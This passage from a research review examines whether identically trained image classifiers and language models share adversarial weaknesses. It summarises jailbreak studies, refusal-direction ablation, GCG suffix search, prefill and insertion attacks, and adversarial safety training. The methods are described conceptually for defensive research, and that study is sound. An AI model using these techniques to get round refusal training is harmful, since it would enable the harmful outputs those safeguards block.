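A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. The outline of a cat is probably robust, because a small perturbation can't turn it into the outline of a dog. A faint texture that is common in photographs of cats may be non-robust.

Their main experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify ordinary photographs:

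1. They took an ordinary trained network and a training image, for example of a dog, and picked another class at random, for example cat.
2. They computed a small perturbation that made the network classify the image as a cat.
3. They labelled the perturbed image "cat", although a person would still see a dog, and did the same for the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

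The new network did far better than guessing. The visible content of its training images was unrelated to their labels, so it must have learned from the perturbations. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also identify the classes in ordinary photographs.

### Why attacks transfer between networks

Suppose two separately trained networks both use a faint texture to recognise cats. An attacker with access to only one of them finds a perturbation that removes the texture from an image. The attack transfers to the second network because it relies on the same texture. If it relied on a different texture, the attack would probably fail to fool the second network.

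Adversarially trained networks share some of their weaknesses. Adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy of Mądry and colleagues' network lowered the original network's accuracy about 60% as much as a direct attack did.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon note in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that attacks aiming for a particular wrong class transfer less well between architectures than attacks that accept any wrong class. Separate networks therefore seem to be more alike in which inputs they fail on than in which wrong answers they give.

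*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) measures how similar 69 architectures are by how well adversarial attacks transfer between them. It reports that changing the initialisation or training settings changes a network less than changing the architecture does. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* reports that models tend to be more similar when their training data or tasks overlap more, and that attacks transfer more easily between similar vision models. Two runs of the same recipe share their data, task and architecture, so by this evidence they should be among the most similar pairs.

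### Comparing networks on inverted images

Transfer gives only indirect evidence about features. A more direct method is to compare how two networks respond internally to the same images, usually in the last layer before the final classification. The most common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which works in three steps:

1. For each neuron, subtract its average activity over all the images.
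2. For each pair of images, multiply the activities of matching neurons within one network and add up the products. This gives a table K for the first network and K′ for the second, with high entries for pairs of images that the network represents similarly.
3. Compare the two tables entry by entry:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ K′ᵢⱼ² )

CKA lies between 0 and 1 and can compare layers of different sizes. If each layer has a single neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons' activities. For example, if three images produce activities of 1, 0 and −1 in one neuron and 2, −1 and −1 in the other, CKA is 3² / (2 × 6) = 0.75.

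Comparing networks on ordinary photographs can overstate their similarity. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, gives the example of eyes and ears, which usually appear together. A network that detects only eyes and one that detects only ears will respond to the same photographs, so the similarity measure CKA will be high even though the networks use different features.

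Image inversion separates such features. It starts with a target image, such as a fish, and a seed image from a different class. Gradient descent then changes the pixels of the seed image to minimise

‖f(s) − f(x)‖₂ / ‖f(x)‖₂,

where f(x) is network A's internal representation of the target and f(s) is its representation of the changing seed image. The finished image looks like the target to network A, but it contains only those features of the target that A uses. If A detects only eyes, the image gains eyes but no ears, and a network that detects only ears won't respond to it as it would to the target.

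*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) shows inverted images of a fish. The images from ordinary networks were almost indistinguishable from the seed image. Robust networks produced visible fins and fish texture, but not the dark background of the original photograph. Ilyas and colleagues had earlier used inversion to build a training set from a robust network's features, and a new network became fairly robust after ordinary training on that set.

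*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) used inverted images to compare networks with different architectures. On these images, the networks were much less similar than they had appeared on ordinary photographs, but they became more similar as their robustness increased. The researchers concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations, whatever their architecture.

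Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, draw a similar conclusion about networks trained with different kinds of loss, some of which use no labels. But they base it on how similarly each network represents clean and attacked images, which doesn't show that separate networks represent images the same way.

### Changing only the seed

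Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, tested whether networks that differed only in their random initialisation shared invariances. An invariance is a change to an image that leaves a network's representation of it the same. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until network A represented it almost exactly like a given photograph. They used CKA to measure how similarly network B represented the noise-based images and the photographs. A high score means that B shares A's invariances.

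The experiment used four ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, two with standard training and two with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 1. The table gives two values where the result depends on which network generated the images.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Shared invariance | 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.93 / 0.94 |
| Same prediction on the generated images | 52% / 35% | 89% / 90% |
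| Shared invariance, worst case | 0.09 / 0.06 | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| CKA on ordinary images | 0.97 | 0.94 |

On ordinary images, the two ordinary networks looked about as similar to each other as the two adversarially trained ones did. The generated images showed that the ordinary networks shared only some of their invariances, while the adversarially trained ones shared nearly all of them. The overlap between ordinary networks was high in the early layers and fell towards the output, but after adversarial training it was about equally high in every layer.

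In the worst-case test, the researchers chose images that A represented the same way as the photograph but B represented as differently as possible. They found such images easily even for the robust pair, so two networks with very similar invariances on average can still disagree on images chosen to make them disagree. The images could be any distance from the photograph, though, so the result doesn't show how often the networks would disagree within a normal perturbation budget.

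In the same study, adversarially trained ResNets and VGGs (an older family of image networks), each trained with two seeds, also shared many invariances across architectures. Even networks trained on different datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, shared many more invariances after adversarial training.

The training method mattered more. Nanda and colleagues compared ResNet-18s trained with standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART. The networks had similar clean and robust accuracy, but their shared invariance was mostly around 0.5. Standard adversarial training and TRADES were the closest pair.

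The high scores between seeds probably reflect features that come from the shared training method, as well as robustness itself. Robustness alone could raise similarity on inverted images, even if two networks had learned rather different features. A robust network is trained to ignore small perturbations, so an image can match its representation of a fish only by containing something visibly fish-like, which any good classifier might recognise. But if this fully explained the high scores, equally robust networks from different training methods should also have scored well above 0.5, and they did not.

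Similarity also depends on which network the images are generated from. Images generated from an adversarially trained network led an ordinary network to the same prediction 56% of the time, but images generated from the ordinary network led the robust one to the same prediction only 14% of the time. An ordinary network seems to use many of the robust network's features plus others that the robust network ignores. Consistent with this, *Uncovering Universal Features* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that the features of one slightly robust network may help to explain those of every ordinary network trained on the same kind of data.

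### Joining two networks together

Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, tested whether one network can use another's representation. They used a technique called stitching, which joins the front layers of one network to the back layers of another through a small connecting layer. This layer feeds the second network weighted mixes of the first network's signals, using the same weights at every position in the image. Training changes only the connecting layer, so the joined network can work well only if the two representations are compatible.

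Both robust networks in the main experiments were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, but with different robust training methods, so this was not a test of the seed alone. The result depended on how the researchers trained the connecting layer:

- When they trained it on clean images, the joined network kept its clean accuracy wherever they made the cut, but a cut in the first half destroyed its robustness.
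- When they trained it on adversarial examples, the joined network kept both its clean accuracy and its robustness under AutoAttack.

Robustness also fell when the researchers cut a robust network and joined it back to itself, so the loss in the first case doesn't show that the networks were incompatible. A single layer trained on clean images was enough to undo much of the robustness.

The connecting layer did not create the robustness in the second case by itself. Adversarially training the layer gave no meaningful robustness when both networks were ordinary, and it also failed for most combinations of a robust and an ordinary network. The two robust networks must therefore have had compatible robust features.

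Cuts close to the output are less informative because each network has already grouped the images into ten clusters by that stage, and the remaining layers only have to assign a label to each cluster. With such cuts, the back of an ordinary network could replace the back of a robust one without loss of robustness. On clean images, even the last few layers of a network trained on house numbers could replace those of a CIFAR-10 network.

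### Similar features, different predictions

Klabunde and colleagues tested the convergence claim more broadly, comparing networks trained on ImageNet, ImageNet100 (a 100-class subset), and CIFAR-10. The ℓ2 training budgets ranged from 0 (ordinary training) to 3 on the two ImageNet datasets and to 1 on CIFAR-10. Both networks in a pair had the same training data and budget but different architectures, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the seed.

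They used three similarity measures in addition to CKA. Procrustes rotates one set of representations to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Jaccard similarity finds the ten images that each network places closest to a given image and compares the two lists. If the lists share five images, they contain 15 distinct images in total, so the score is 5/15, or about 0.33. Representation topology divergence compares the overall shape of the two sets of representations.

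On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets, which supports Jones and colleagues. On ordinary images, all four measures rose on ImageNet, but only Jaccard rose significantly on ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 result may partly reflect uneven training. At a budget of 1, the networks' clean accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 86.1%. The ResNet-18 had 81.9% clean accuracy at a budget of 0.25 but 90.3% at 0.5, although a larger budget normally lowers clean accuracy. Networks that differ this much in quality would probably differ in their representations, whatever the effect of robustness.

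The predictions are harder to reconcile with convergence. On ordinary images, the more robust two networks were, the less often they chose the same class. This happened even on ImageNet, where their representations became more similar. The researchers checked whether the networks disagreed mainly on images they represented differently, and found little sign that they did. By three of the four measures, the representations were slightly more similar on the images where the networks disagreed.

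That left the final layer, which turns the representation into a class. Klabunde and colleagues took the most robust ImageNet networks, replaced this layer with a newly initialised one, and trained the new layer for 30 epochs on ordinary images. The networks then agreed more often than before, and more often than ordinary networks did, except in pairs that included the weak ResNet-18. With the new layers, the networks were less accurate on clean images and somewhat less robust.

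The researchers suggest that the earlier layers settle late in training, which leaves the final layer too little time to reach the same solution across networks. If so, the disagreement depends on when training stops and is fairly easy to reduce. Freezing the earlier layers and training the final layer for longer on adversarial examples instead of clean ones would show whether networks can agree more without losing robustness.

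### Does lower accuracy explain the disagreement?

Robust networks make more mistakes on clean images, and two networks that are wrong more often have more opportunities to disagree. If their accuracies are a and b, their predictions can agree on at most

1 − |a − b|

of the images. This happens when the less accurate network is right only where the other is right too, and they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. If a + b is at least 1, the lowest possible agreement is a + b − 1, which happens when their correct answers overlap as little as possible. The table applies these limits to the least and most accurate ImageNet architectures in the study.

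| | Ordinary training | Training budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 69.8% | 53.1% |
| WideResNet-50-4, clean accuracy | 77.9% | 69.7% |
| Highest possible agreement | 91.9% | 83.4% |
| Lowest possible agreement | 47.7% | 22.8% |

Klabunde and colleagues found that average agreement was well below the upper limit, so differences in accuracy did not force it down. But agreement rose relative to the range between the two limits. For example, if agreement between the two networks in the table fell from 80% to 68%, it would still move from 73% to 75% of the way up the possible range.

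The researchers note that the lower limit is unrealistic, since networks usually get the same easy images right. The relative figure may therefore exaggerate how similar the robust networks are. Still, lower accuracy could explain much of the fall in agreement, so the fall alone is weak evidence that robust networks diverge.

Accuracy can't fully explain how much the networks agree, because they were less accurate with the new final layers than with the old ones but agreed more. Something in the original final layers must have made the robust networks agree less. A score that corrects for chance agreement, like error consistency (κ), would allow a fairer comparison across robustness levels than raw agreement or the position between the two limits.

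### How much each image can withstand

All of these agreement figures are for clean or inverted images. To find out whether networks fail on the same inputs under attack, we can measure the smallest perturbation that makes each network misclassify each image, and check whether its size depends more on the image or on the network.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues searched for each image's critical ε on 12 networks trained on handwritten digits. The critical ε is the largest ℓ∞ budget at which a verification program can prove that the prediction stays correct. They tried values between 0.001 and 0.399 in steps of 0.002, with a one-hour limit for each proof. The networks had different architectures, and none was adversarially trained.

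They then ranked the images by critical ε for each network. The rank correlation between two networks averaged 0.55 on 100 training images (range 0.18 to 0.82) and 0.39 on 100 test images (range 0.13 to 0.72). Correlations tended to be higher between networks with similar architectures. On the test images, the correlation was moderate at best for most pairs, although the paper describes it as generally strong.

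We can translate these correlations into shared failures. Suppose the attack budget is large enough that each of two networks fails on 50 of 100 images. If the logarithms of their critical ε values follow a joint normal distribution with rank correlation r, they have

100 · ( 1/4 + arcsin(2 sin(πr/6)) / 2π )

failures in common on average. The assumption is reasonable here, because Bosman and colleagues found that the critical ε values of 11 of the 12 networks were consistent with a log-normal distribution.

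| Rank correlation | Shared failures (out of 50) |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated networks) | 25 |
| 0.13 (lowest, test images) | 27 |
| 0.39 (average, test images) | 32 |
| 0.55 (average, training images) | 35 |
| 0.82 (highest, training images) | 41 |
| 1 (identical rankings) | 50 |

A typical pair would share about 32 failures on test images, only 7 more than if the networks were unrelated. The higher correlations on training images suggest that some of the agreement comes from training on the same examples.

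Networks that fail on the same image may fail in different ways. Bosman and colleagues found that the adversarial examples for a given image differed between networks and led to different wrong classes. Which network was more robust also depended on the perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.012, one network withstood attacks on all the training images it had classified correctly and another on 93% of them. At 0.04, the first withstood attacks on 49% and the second on 66%.

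Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, compared five MNIST networks with ordinary training and five with adversarial training, varying only the seed within each group. For each network, they found the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changes its prediction on an image, then the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on. For the one image they show, the lengths of these perturbations varied less across seeds than across images for a single seed. The image therefore seems to matter more than the seed under both kinds of training, but one image of a digit can't show how general this is.

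The CIFAR-10 part of the study used one seed per network, partly because the MNIST results had varied little. It compared a ResNet-50 with a much larger WideResNet and found that adversarial training changed the distance to the decision boundary much more than the architecture did. Adversarial training also tended to increase the variety of wrong classes near an image, and did so for eight of the ten original classes in the ResNet-50. With more wrong classes nearby, two robust networks have more ways to fail differently on the same image.

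### What stable averages imply about shared failures

The most direct test would be to attack several adversarially trained networks that differ only in their seed and calculate κ from the images on which each one fails. The spread in robust accuracy between seeds already gives a rough estimate of how often their failures differ. If the outcomes on different images are independent, a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points means that for about 8% of the CIFAR-10 test images, one of two networks fails and the other doesn't.

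The five networks of Wu and colleagues had an average robust accuracy of 52.6%. Networks with that accuracy and unrelated failures would agree on about 50% of the images, so 92% agreement gives

κ = (0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.84.

By this estimate, networks trained with different seeds fail on mostly the same images. If their failures were unrelated, with every image equally likely to withstand the attack, the standard deviation would be about 0.5 points instead of 0.2.

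The estimate could be too high if gains on some images tend to come with losses on others. For example, a network that labels more borderline images as cats will withstand more attacks on cat images and fewer on dog images. Two networks trained from different seeds could then differ on many images but have almost the same overall robust accuracy. Measuring robust accuracy for each class would reveal this, because it would vary between seeds much more than one would expect from the variation in overall accuracy.

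## Do language models trained the same way fail on the same attacks?

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of general text. Post-training shapes how it behaves as an assistant, including which requests it refuses. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse, for example by presenting the request as part of a role-playing story.

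The threat models for images don't carry over well to language models. A perturbation to a photograph has to be small, because a cat altered until it looks like a dog should get a new label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that a harmful response is a failure whatever the prompt was, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything. Attackers also can't adjust text by small gradient steps, as PGD adjusts pixels, and the best jailbreaks often came from people, not automated searches. There is no correct label to compare the output with, so researchers usually ask another language model, known as a judge, whether the response is harmful or whether it is a refusal.

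One common defence is adversarial training on attacks that have already worked. Developers add jailbreak prompts to the post-training data, paired with the refusals the model should give. Unlike the attacks in PGD training, these are fixed in advance, so two runs on the same data train against the same attacks, however much their weights differ.

### 150 models and 3,212 jailbreaks

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether models with the same training have the same weaknesses. They used DataDecide, a public collection of pretrained models covering 25 data recipes, each a body of pretraining text with its own sources and filters. For each recipe, they took three one-billion-parameter base models (models that have finished pretraining), each pretrained with a different seed. They post-trained each base model twice,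 using a different seed each time to change only the order of the training examples. This gave 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

In post-training, the model first learned to imitate example responses through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then to favour the better of two responses through direct preference optimisation (DPO). About 13% of the 866,138 SFT examples were safety data, including jailbreaks collected from real use.

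Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. WildJailbreak supplied 2,000 of them, and the other 1,212 came from the HarmBench benchmark, each combining one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 reusable jailbreak templates. Chang and colleagues removed prompts that overlapped too much with the post-training data. A judge called WildGuard classified each response as a refusal or non-refusal, which gave a non-refusal rate for every model on every prompt.

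### Correcting for sampling noise

Chang and colleagues compared models by correlating their non-refusal rates across the prompts. These rates are noisy, so even the rates of two identical models would not correlate perfectly. If a prompt breaks a model half the time, the rate measured from 20 responses has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

The correction starts by measuring how well each model agrees with itself. Chang and colleagues split the 20 responses to each prompt into two sets of ten and calculated the correlation h between the rates from the two sets. The reliability of the full set of 20 is then

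ρ = 2h / (1 + h),

and the corrected correlation between models a and b is

r / √(ρₐ · ρᵦ),

where r is the correlation they measured. For example, if h is 0.90 for both models, ρ is 0.947. A measured correlation of 0.933 then becomes 0.933 / 0.947 = 0.985.

As a check, they post-trained twelve models again from the same base models and seeds, changing only how the software divided the SFT computation between processors. The corrected correlation between the old and new versions averaged 0.9999, so the correction does give about 1 for models that behave alike.

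### Same data, different weaknesses

The table shows corrected correlations averaged over the 25 recipes. The last column covers only the HarmBench prompts, with the average effect of each template and each request subtracted.

| What the two models share | All jailbreak prompts | Template and request effects removed |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.946 |
| The pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 | 0.421 |
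| Neither | 0.779 | 0.365 |

A new post-training seed hardly changes which jailbreaks work. A new pretraining run lowers the correlation between models' jailbreak results by 0.173, and changing the pretraining data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Pairs of models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.966 or higher, compared with 0.863 or lower for pairs from different runs.

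The data had a small effect partly because most of the recipes are similar. One recipe kept only the 3% of documents that scored highest on a filter for educational text. Its models correlated at 0.794 across runs but only 0.647 with models from other recipes, so an unusual enough recipe can matter almost as much as the run.

The correlation is still high, at 0.811, but much of it arises because all the models tend to refuse the plainest harmful requests and comply when the strongest templates are used. With those effects removed, the correlation between two runs of the same recipe falls to 0.421. The same templates tend to be strong against both runs, but which template works with which request varies much more between them.

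Many jailbreaks also work across training runs. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model and tried them on a model from another run of the same recipe. The prompts worked 93% as often on the second model. Only about 0.2% of prompts broke one model at least nine times in ten and the other at most once in ten. The runs differ mainly in how often a given jailbreak works, rather than in whether it works at all.

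### Repeating a run from its own seed

The pretraining seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. If the seed determined which jailbreaks work, two runs from the same seed should have nearly the same weaknesses. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one base model twice more from its original seed. They also trained two base models that shared only the initial weights or only the data order with an existing run.

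| What the two pretraining runs share | Corrected correlation | Comparison: runs that share neither |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.844 | 0.814 |
| Initial weights only | 0.822 | 0.823 |
| Data order only | 0.822 | 0.823 |

Models from separate runs agreed less than two post-trainings of one run, and repeating the run from its own seed closed less than a fifth of that gap. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order made no detectable difference. The two post-trained copies share the same finished base model, so their agreement comes from that particular run and can't be reproduced by the seed alone.

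The reruns diverged because of rounding differences in the hardware, which the seed doesn't control. Two runs with the same seed differed in almost all their weight matrices after one step. By the end, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed were.

Post-training has the same rounding differences, yet repeating it gave a correlation of 0.9999. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that training becomes less sensitive to tiny changes after its early steps. The correlation doesn't show when during pretraining the weaknesses form, and the end of pretraining may matter too. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found in *Similar Models Learn Differently* that changing only the last stretch of pretraining data affected how well refusals survived later training.

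The 0.030 advantage of a shared seed is uncertain because it comes from only one seed, and agreement within the three pairs of original runs ranged from 0.793 to 0.833. On harmless prompts, the reruns agreed less than runs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851). The results for shared weights and shared data order come from only four base models, too few to rule out an effect of a few hundredths.

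### A similar refusal mechanism, encoded differently

Chang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of twelve of the models, which came from three pretraining runs of one recipe. For each model, they calculated a refusal direction, the difference between its average activity on harmful and on harmless instructions. Removing this direction raised the average non-refusal rate on plain harmful requests from 26% to 94%.

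Two models from the same run had nearly identical refusal directions (cosine similarity 0.95). Between runs the similarity was about zero, and removing one run's direction from another run's model had almost no effect. After the researchers rotated the direction to match the other model's internal activity, removing it had about 90% of the effect of removing that model's own direction. Models from different runs seem to have learned similar mechanisms but encoded them differently, as Manning-Coe and colleagues found in small networks. The evidence is incomplete, because for some models the rotation depended heavily on formatting tokens that appear in every prompt.

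They then tested whether the strength of this refusal signal explains why the models have different weaknesses. For each jailbreak prompt, they set the signal in one model to its strength in a model from another run. This moved the correlation between the two models about 49% of the way to the level seen between two models from the same run. Assigning the same values to the wrong prompts made the two models less similar. How strongly each prompt triggers refusal at one point in the network therefore accounts for about half of the difference between runs.

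### How often a model breaks

The pretraining data influences how often a model breaks more than which prompts break it. Chang and colleagues calculated each model's average non-refusal rate, adjusted it for the judge's errors, and split the variance between models into three sources.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
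| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The intervals are wide, and the ranking of the shares depends on the judge. With a second judge, Qwen3Guard, the shares were 23%, 49% and 28%, and the pretraining run had the largest. Under both judges, differences between runs and seeds account for at least half of the variance.

Before adjustment for the judge's errors, the standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points between pretraining runs and 2.1 between post-training seeds. If a study trains B base models on a recipe and post-trains each with P seeds, its estimate of the recipe's average has a standard error of

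√( 2.7² / B + 2.1² / (B · P) ).

With a single model, the standard error is 3.4 points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes (3.5 points). When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model of each, 23% of the comparisons contradicted the ranking based on all six models per recipe. Adding a second pretraining run reduces the standard error more than adding post-training seeds. The standard error is 2.4 points for two base models with one post-training each, compared with 2.9 for one base model with four post-trainings.

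These differences are much larger than the 0.2 points typical of adversarially trained image classifiers. The comparison is rough because each image classifier faced attacks made against it, while every language model faced the same list of prompts.

### Does the best attack stay the best?

Security testers often rank attacks by how well they work on one model. Of the 91 HarmBench templates, the same one had the highest success rate on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run and 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe. The 27% figure is far above the roughly 1% expected by chance, but too low to assume that the best attack on one model will also be the best on a model from another run.

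The full ranking of templates is also less stable between runs than within one. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points, the order reversed 2.2% of the time within a run and 25.3% of the time between runs of the same recipe. Leads of more than 20 points reversed 8.9% of the time between runs. Each template's score comes from only 5 to 24 prompts, so part of its lead may reflect the particular requests it was paired with.

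A model's weaknesses are specific enough to identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and, using only the non-refusal rates, correctly matched all 75 to the other model from the same run. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still succeeded 98% of the time. Identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar run was much harder and worked for 24 of 50 models.

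### Randomness in training and in sampling

A safety score can change because someone trains the model again or because the same model writes a different response. Responses differ because of sampling: a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the program that runs it picks one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely token.

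In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of harmless questions and answers, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave the fine-tuned models 440 plain harmful requests and measured how many the models fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed.

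At temperature 0, the differences came from the training seed. At temperature 0.7, sampling added to them. In the most extreme case, models with the same data and settings fulfilled from 73% to 82% of the requests. With 440 requests, sampling alone would give each score a standard deviation of at most about 2 points, so five scores would typically span less than 5 points. Much of the nine-point gap therefore probably comes from training, though it is the largest of many gaps in the study. Llama was more harmful on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges overlapped so much that a study that fine-tuned Llama with only one seed might have found the opposite.

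In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters the same 876 plain harmful requests, varying only the sampling. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. Even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% did, which Larsen attributes to hardware nondeterminism and inconsistent judging.

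Collecting more responses from a model reduces sampling noise but not the variation between training runs. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, sampling contributed a standard deviation of only 0.15 points to a model's average non-refusal rate, because each average covered more than 64,000 responses. Sampling noise matters more for single prompts. About 24% of the variance in one model's measured rates across prompts was specific to that model. Of that, 16 percentage points came from the pretraining run, 1.5 from the post-training seed and 6 from sampling, the only part that more responses would remove.

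### Judges that miss refusals

WildGuard often misclassified refusals as compliance. In a check of 383 responses to the jailbreak prompts, it labeled 55% as non-refusals, while two members of the research team labeled 30% that way. It missed very few real non-refusals, but the researchers confirmed only 53% of the ones it flagged. Correcting for these errors lowers the models' average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%.

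Other judges have similar problems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on responses to common attacks, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. That result exaggerates the problem for ordinary evaluations, because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already called harmful, which excluded most easy refusals. WildGuard, which was not among the four, matched human labels about 80% of the time in the jailbreak check by Chang and colleagues.

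The judge's errors could also make models look more alike than they are, because two models from one pretraining run write nearly identical responses and the judge may make the same mistake on both. To test this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing the judge's labels or knowing which model wrote each response. By these labels, models from the same run correlated at 0.635 and models from different runs at 0.479. Both figures are low because each model had only three responses per prompt and the researchers did not correct for the noise.

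Human labels gave a difference of 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294), so the effect does not come from the judge alone. The judge's labels gave a larger difference, 0.203, on the same responses. The human-labeled sample is too small to show whether the judge's labels inflate the effect, and it covers only two pretraining runs.

### Different safety data and larger models

All the results so far come from models that received the same safety data. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in SFT with the same number from other public collections, then repeated post-training on the three base models of one recipe. Models from the same run still agreed more (0.966) than models from different runs (0.788).

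But two models from the same pretraining run with different safety data correlated at only 0.558. Changing the safety data altered the weaknesses more than changing the run had under the original safety data. The pretraining run therefore matters most when post-training stays the same, and is not the main influence on jailbreak resistance in general.

Nearly all of this drop came from the WildJailbreak prompts, where the correlation was 0.390, compared with 0.821 on the HarmBench prompts. The original safety data included training prompts from WildJailbreak and the replacement did not, so the likely explanation is that training on one family of attacks changes a model's response to that family most. With the replacement data, the models' average non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25%, so they were not weaker overall, although Chang and colleagues had expected the rate to rise.

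Every model in the study had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants. The gap between same-run and different-run correlations was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. Three sizes and one data recipe are too little to predict whether the gap would shrink further in larger models. Testing this directly would take a lot of computing, since it needs several complete pretraining runs on the same data. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 processor-hours.

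The post-training also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own responses. The prompts came from a fixed list and were not adapted to any particular model. An attacker who adapted them could look for each model's weaknesses, and two models that fail on different prompts from the list might then be equally easy to break.

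## Does the order of training change how well a language model resists attack?

Chang and colleagues took the jailbreaks they used in post-training from a fixed collection. Several other methods make new attacks during training, as adversarial training for images does. Depending on the method, the attack changes the prompt, the model's internal activity or the beginning of its answer.

### Training on fresh attacks

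Searching for adversarial prompts is slow because text can't change by small amounts. GCG, a well-known search method, adds a string of tokens to a harmful request, uses gradients to find promising replacements for individual tokens, and keeps those that make a compliant answer more likely. This can take hundreds of steps for one prompt, so repeating it for every training batch takes a lot of compute.

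Latent adversarial training avoids the problem by perturbing the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. These can change by any amount, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. If x is a harmful request, r a refusal and h the activations at some layer, the objective is

min over θ of the average over (x, r) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log p_θ(r | x, h + δ) ]

The inner search looks for the perturbation δ that makes the refusal least likely, and the weight update then makes the refusal more likely despite that perturbation. But there may be no real prompt that produces the perturbed activations, so resisting them doesn't guarantee resistance to jailbreaks. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, mention a variant called refusal-feature adversarial training, which builds on evidence that refusal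 depends on a few directions in a model's activations, like the refusal directions that Chang and colleagues measured.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) search for worst-case partial answers. In a prefill attack, the attacker makes the model's answer begin with a few words of compliance. The model then tends to keep complying, because each token depends on the ones before it. Lyu and colleagues found that the attack also works in the middle of an answer. They cut off a refusal at a random point, added the beginning of a harmful answer, and let the model continue. This insertion attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on two chat models.

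They argue that this happens because ordinary safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. Once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training can predict much of the rest, so the later tokens produce little gradient. This resembles gradient starvation in image classifiers. The proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain, but their measured probabilities were only around 0.5. At that probability, the gradient on the correct token's score is still half its maximum, so the effect is probably weaker than the proof implies.

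Their training method works as follows:

1. The program takes a harmful request x, a refusal r and a harmful answer.
2. It cuts the refusal at 32 random points and adds the first 50 tokens of the harmful answer after each cut.
3. It gives each of these partial answers, τ, a score of Φ(τ) = H(τ) − R(τ). H is the average log-probability per token of continuing the harmful answer, and R is the same average for the likeliest of four short refusals.
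4. It picks the partial answer with the highest score, τ*, and changes the weights to reduce −log p_θ(r | τ*), so that the model returns to the refusal.

For example, if the harmful continuation of one partial answer averages −0.5 per token and the best refusal averages −2, the score is 1.5. Another partial answer with averages of −0.8 and −1 scores only 0.2, so training would use the first. Half the weight in the full loss goes to ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

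Mądry and colleagues use the same loss for the attack and the weight update. Here the attack maximises Φ while the update minimises a different loss, so Danskin's theorem would not justify the procedure even under ideal conditions.

Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of giving Llama-2-7B-Chat further safety training. The table shows average attack success over three runs, by the number of harmful tokens in the attack.

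| Training | Insertion, 25 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens | Prefill, 25 tokens | Prefill, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
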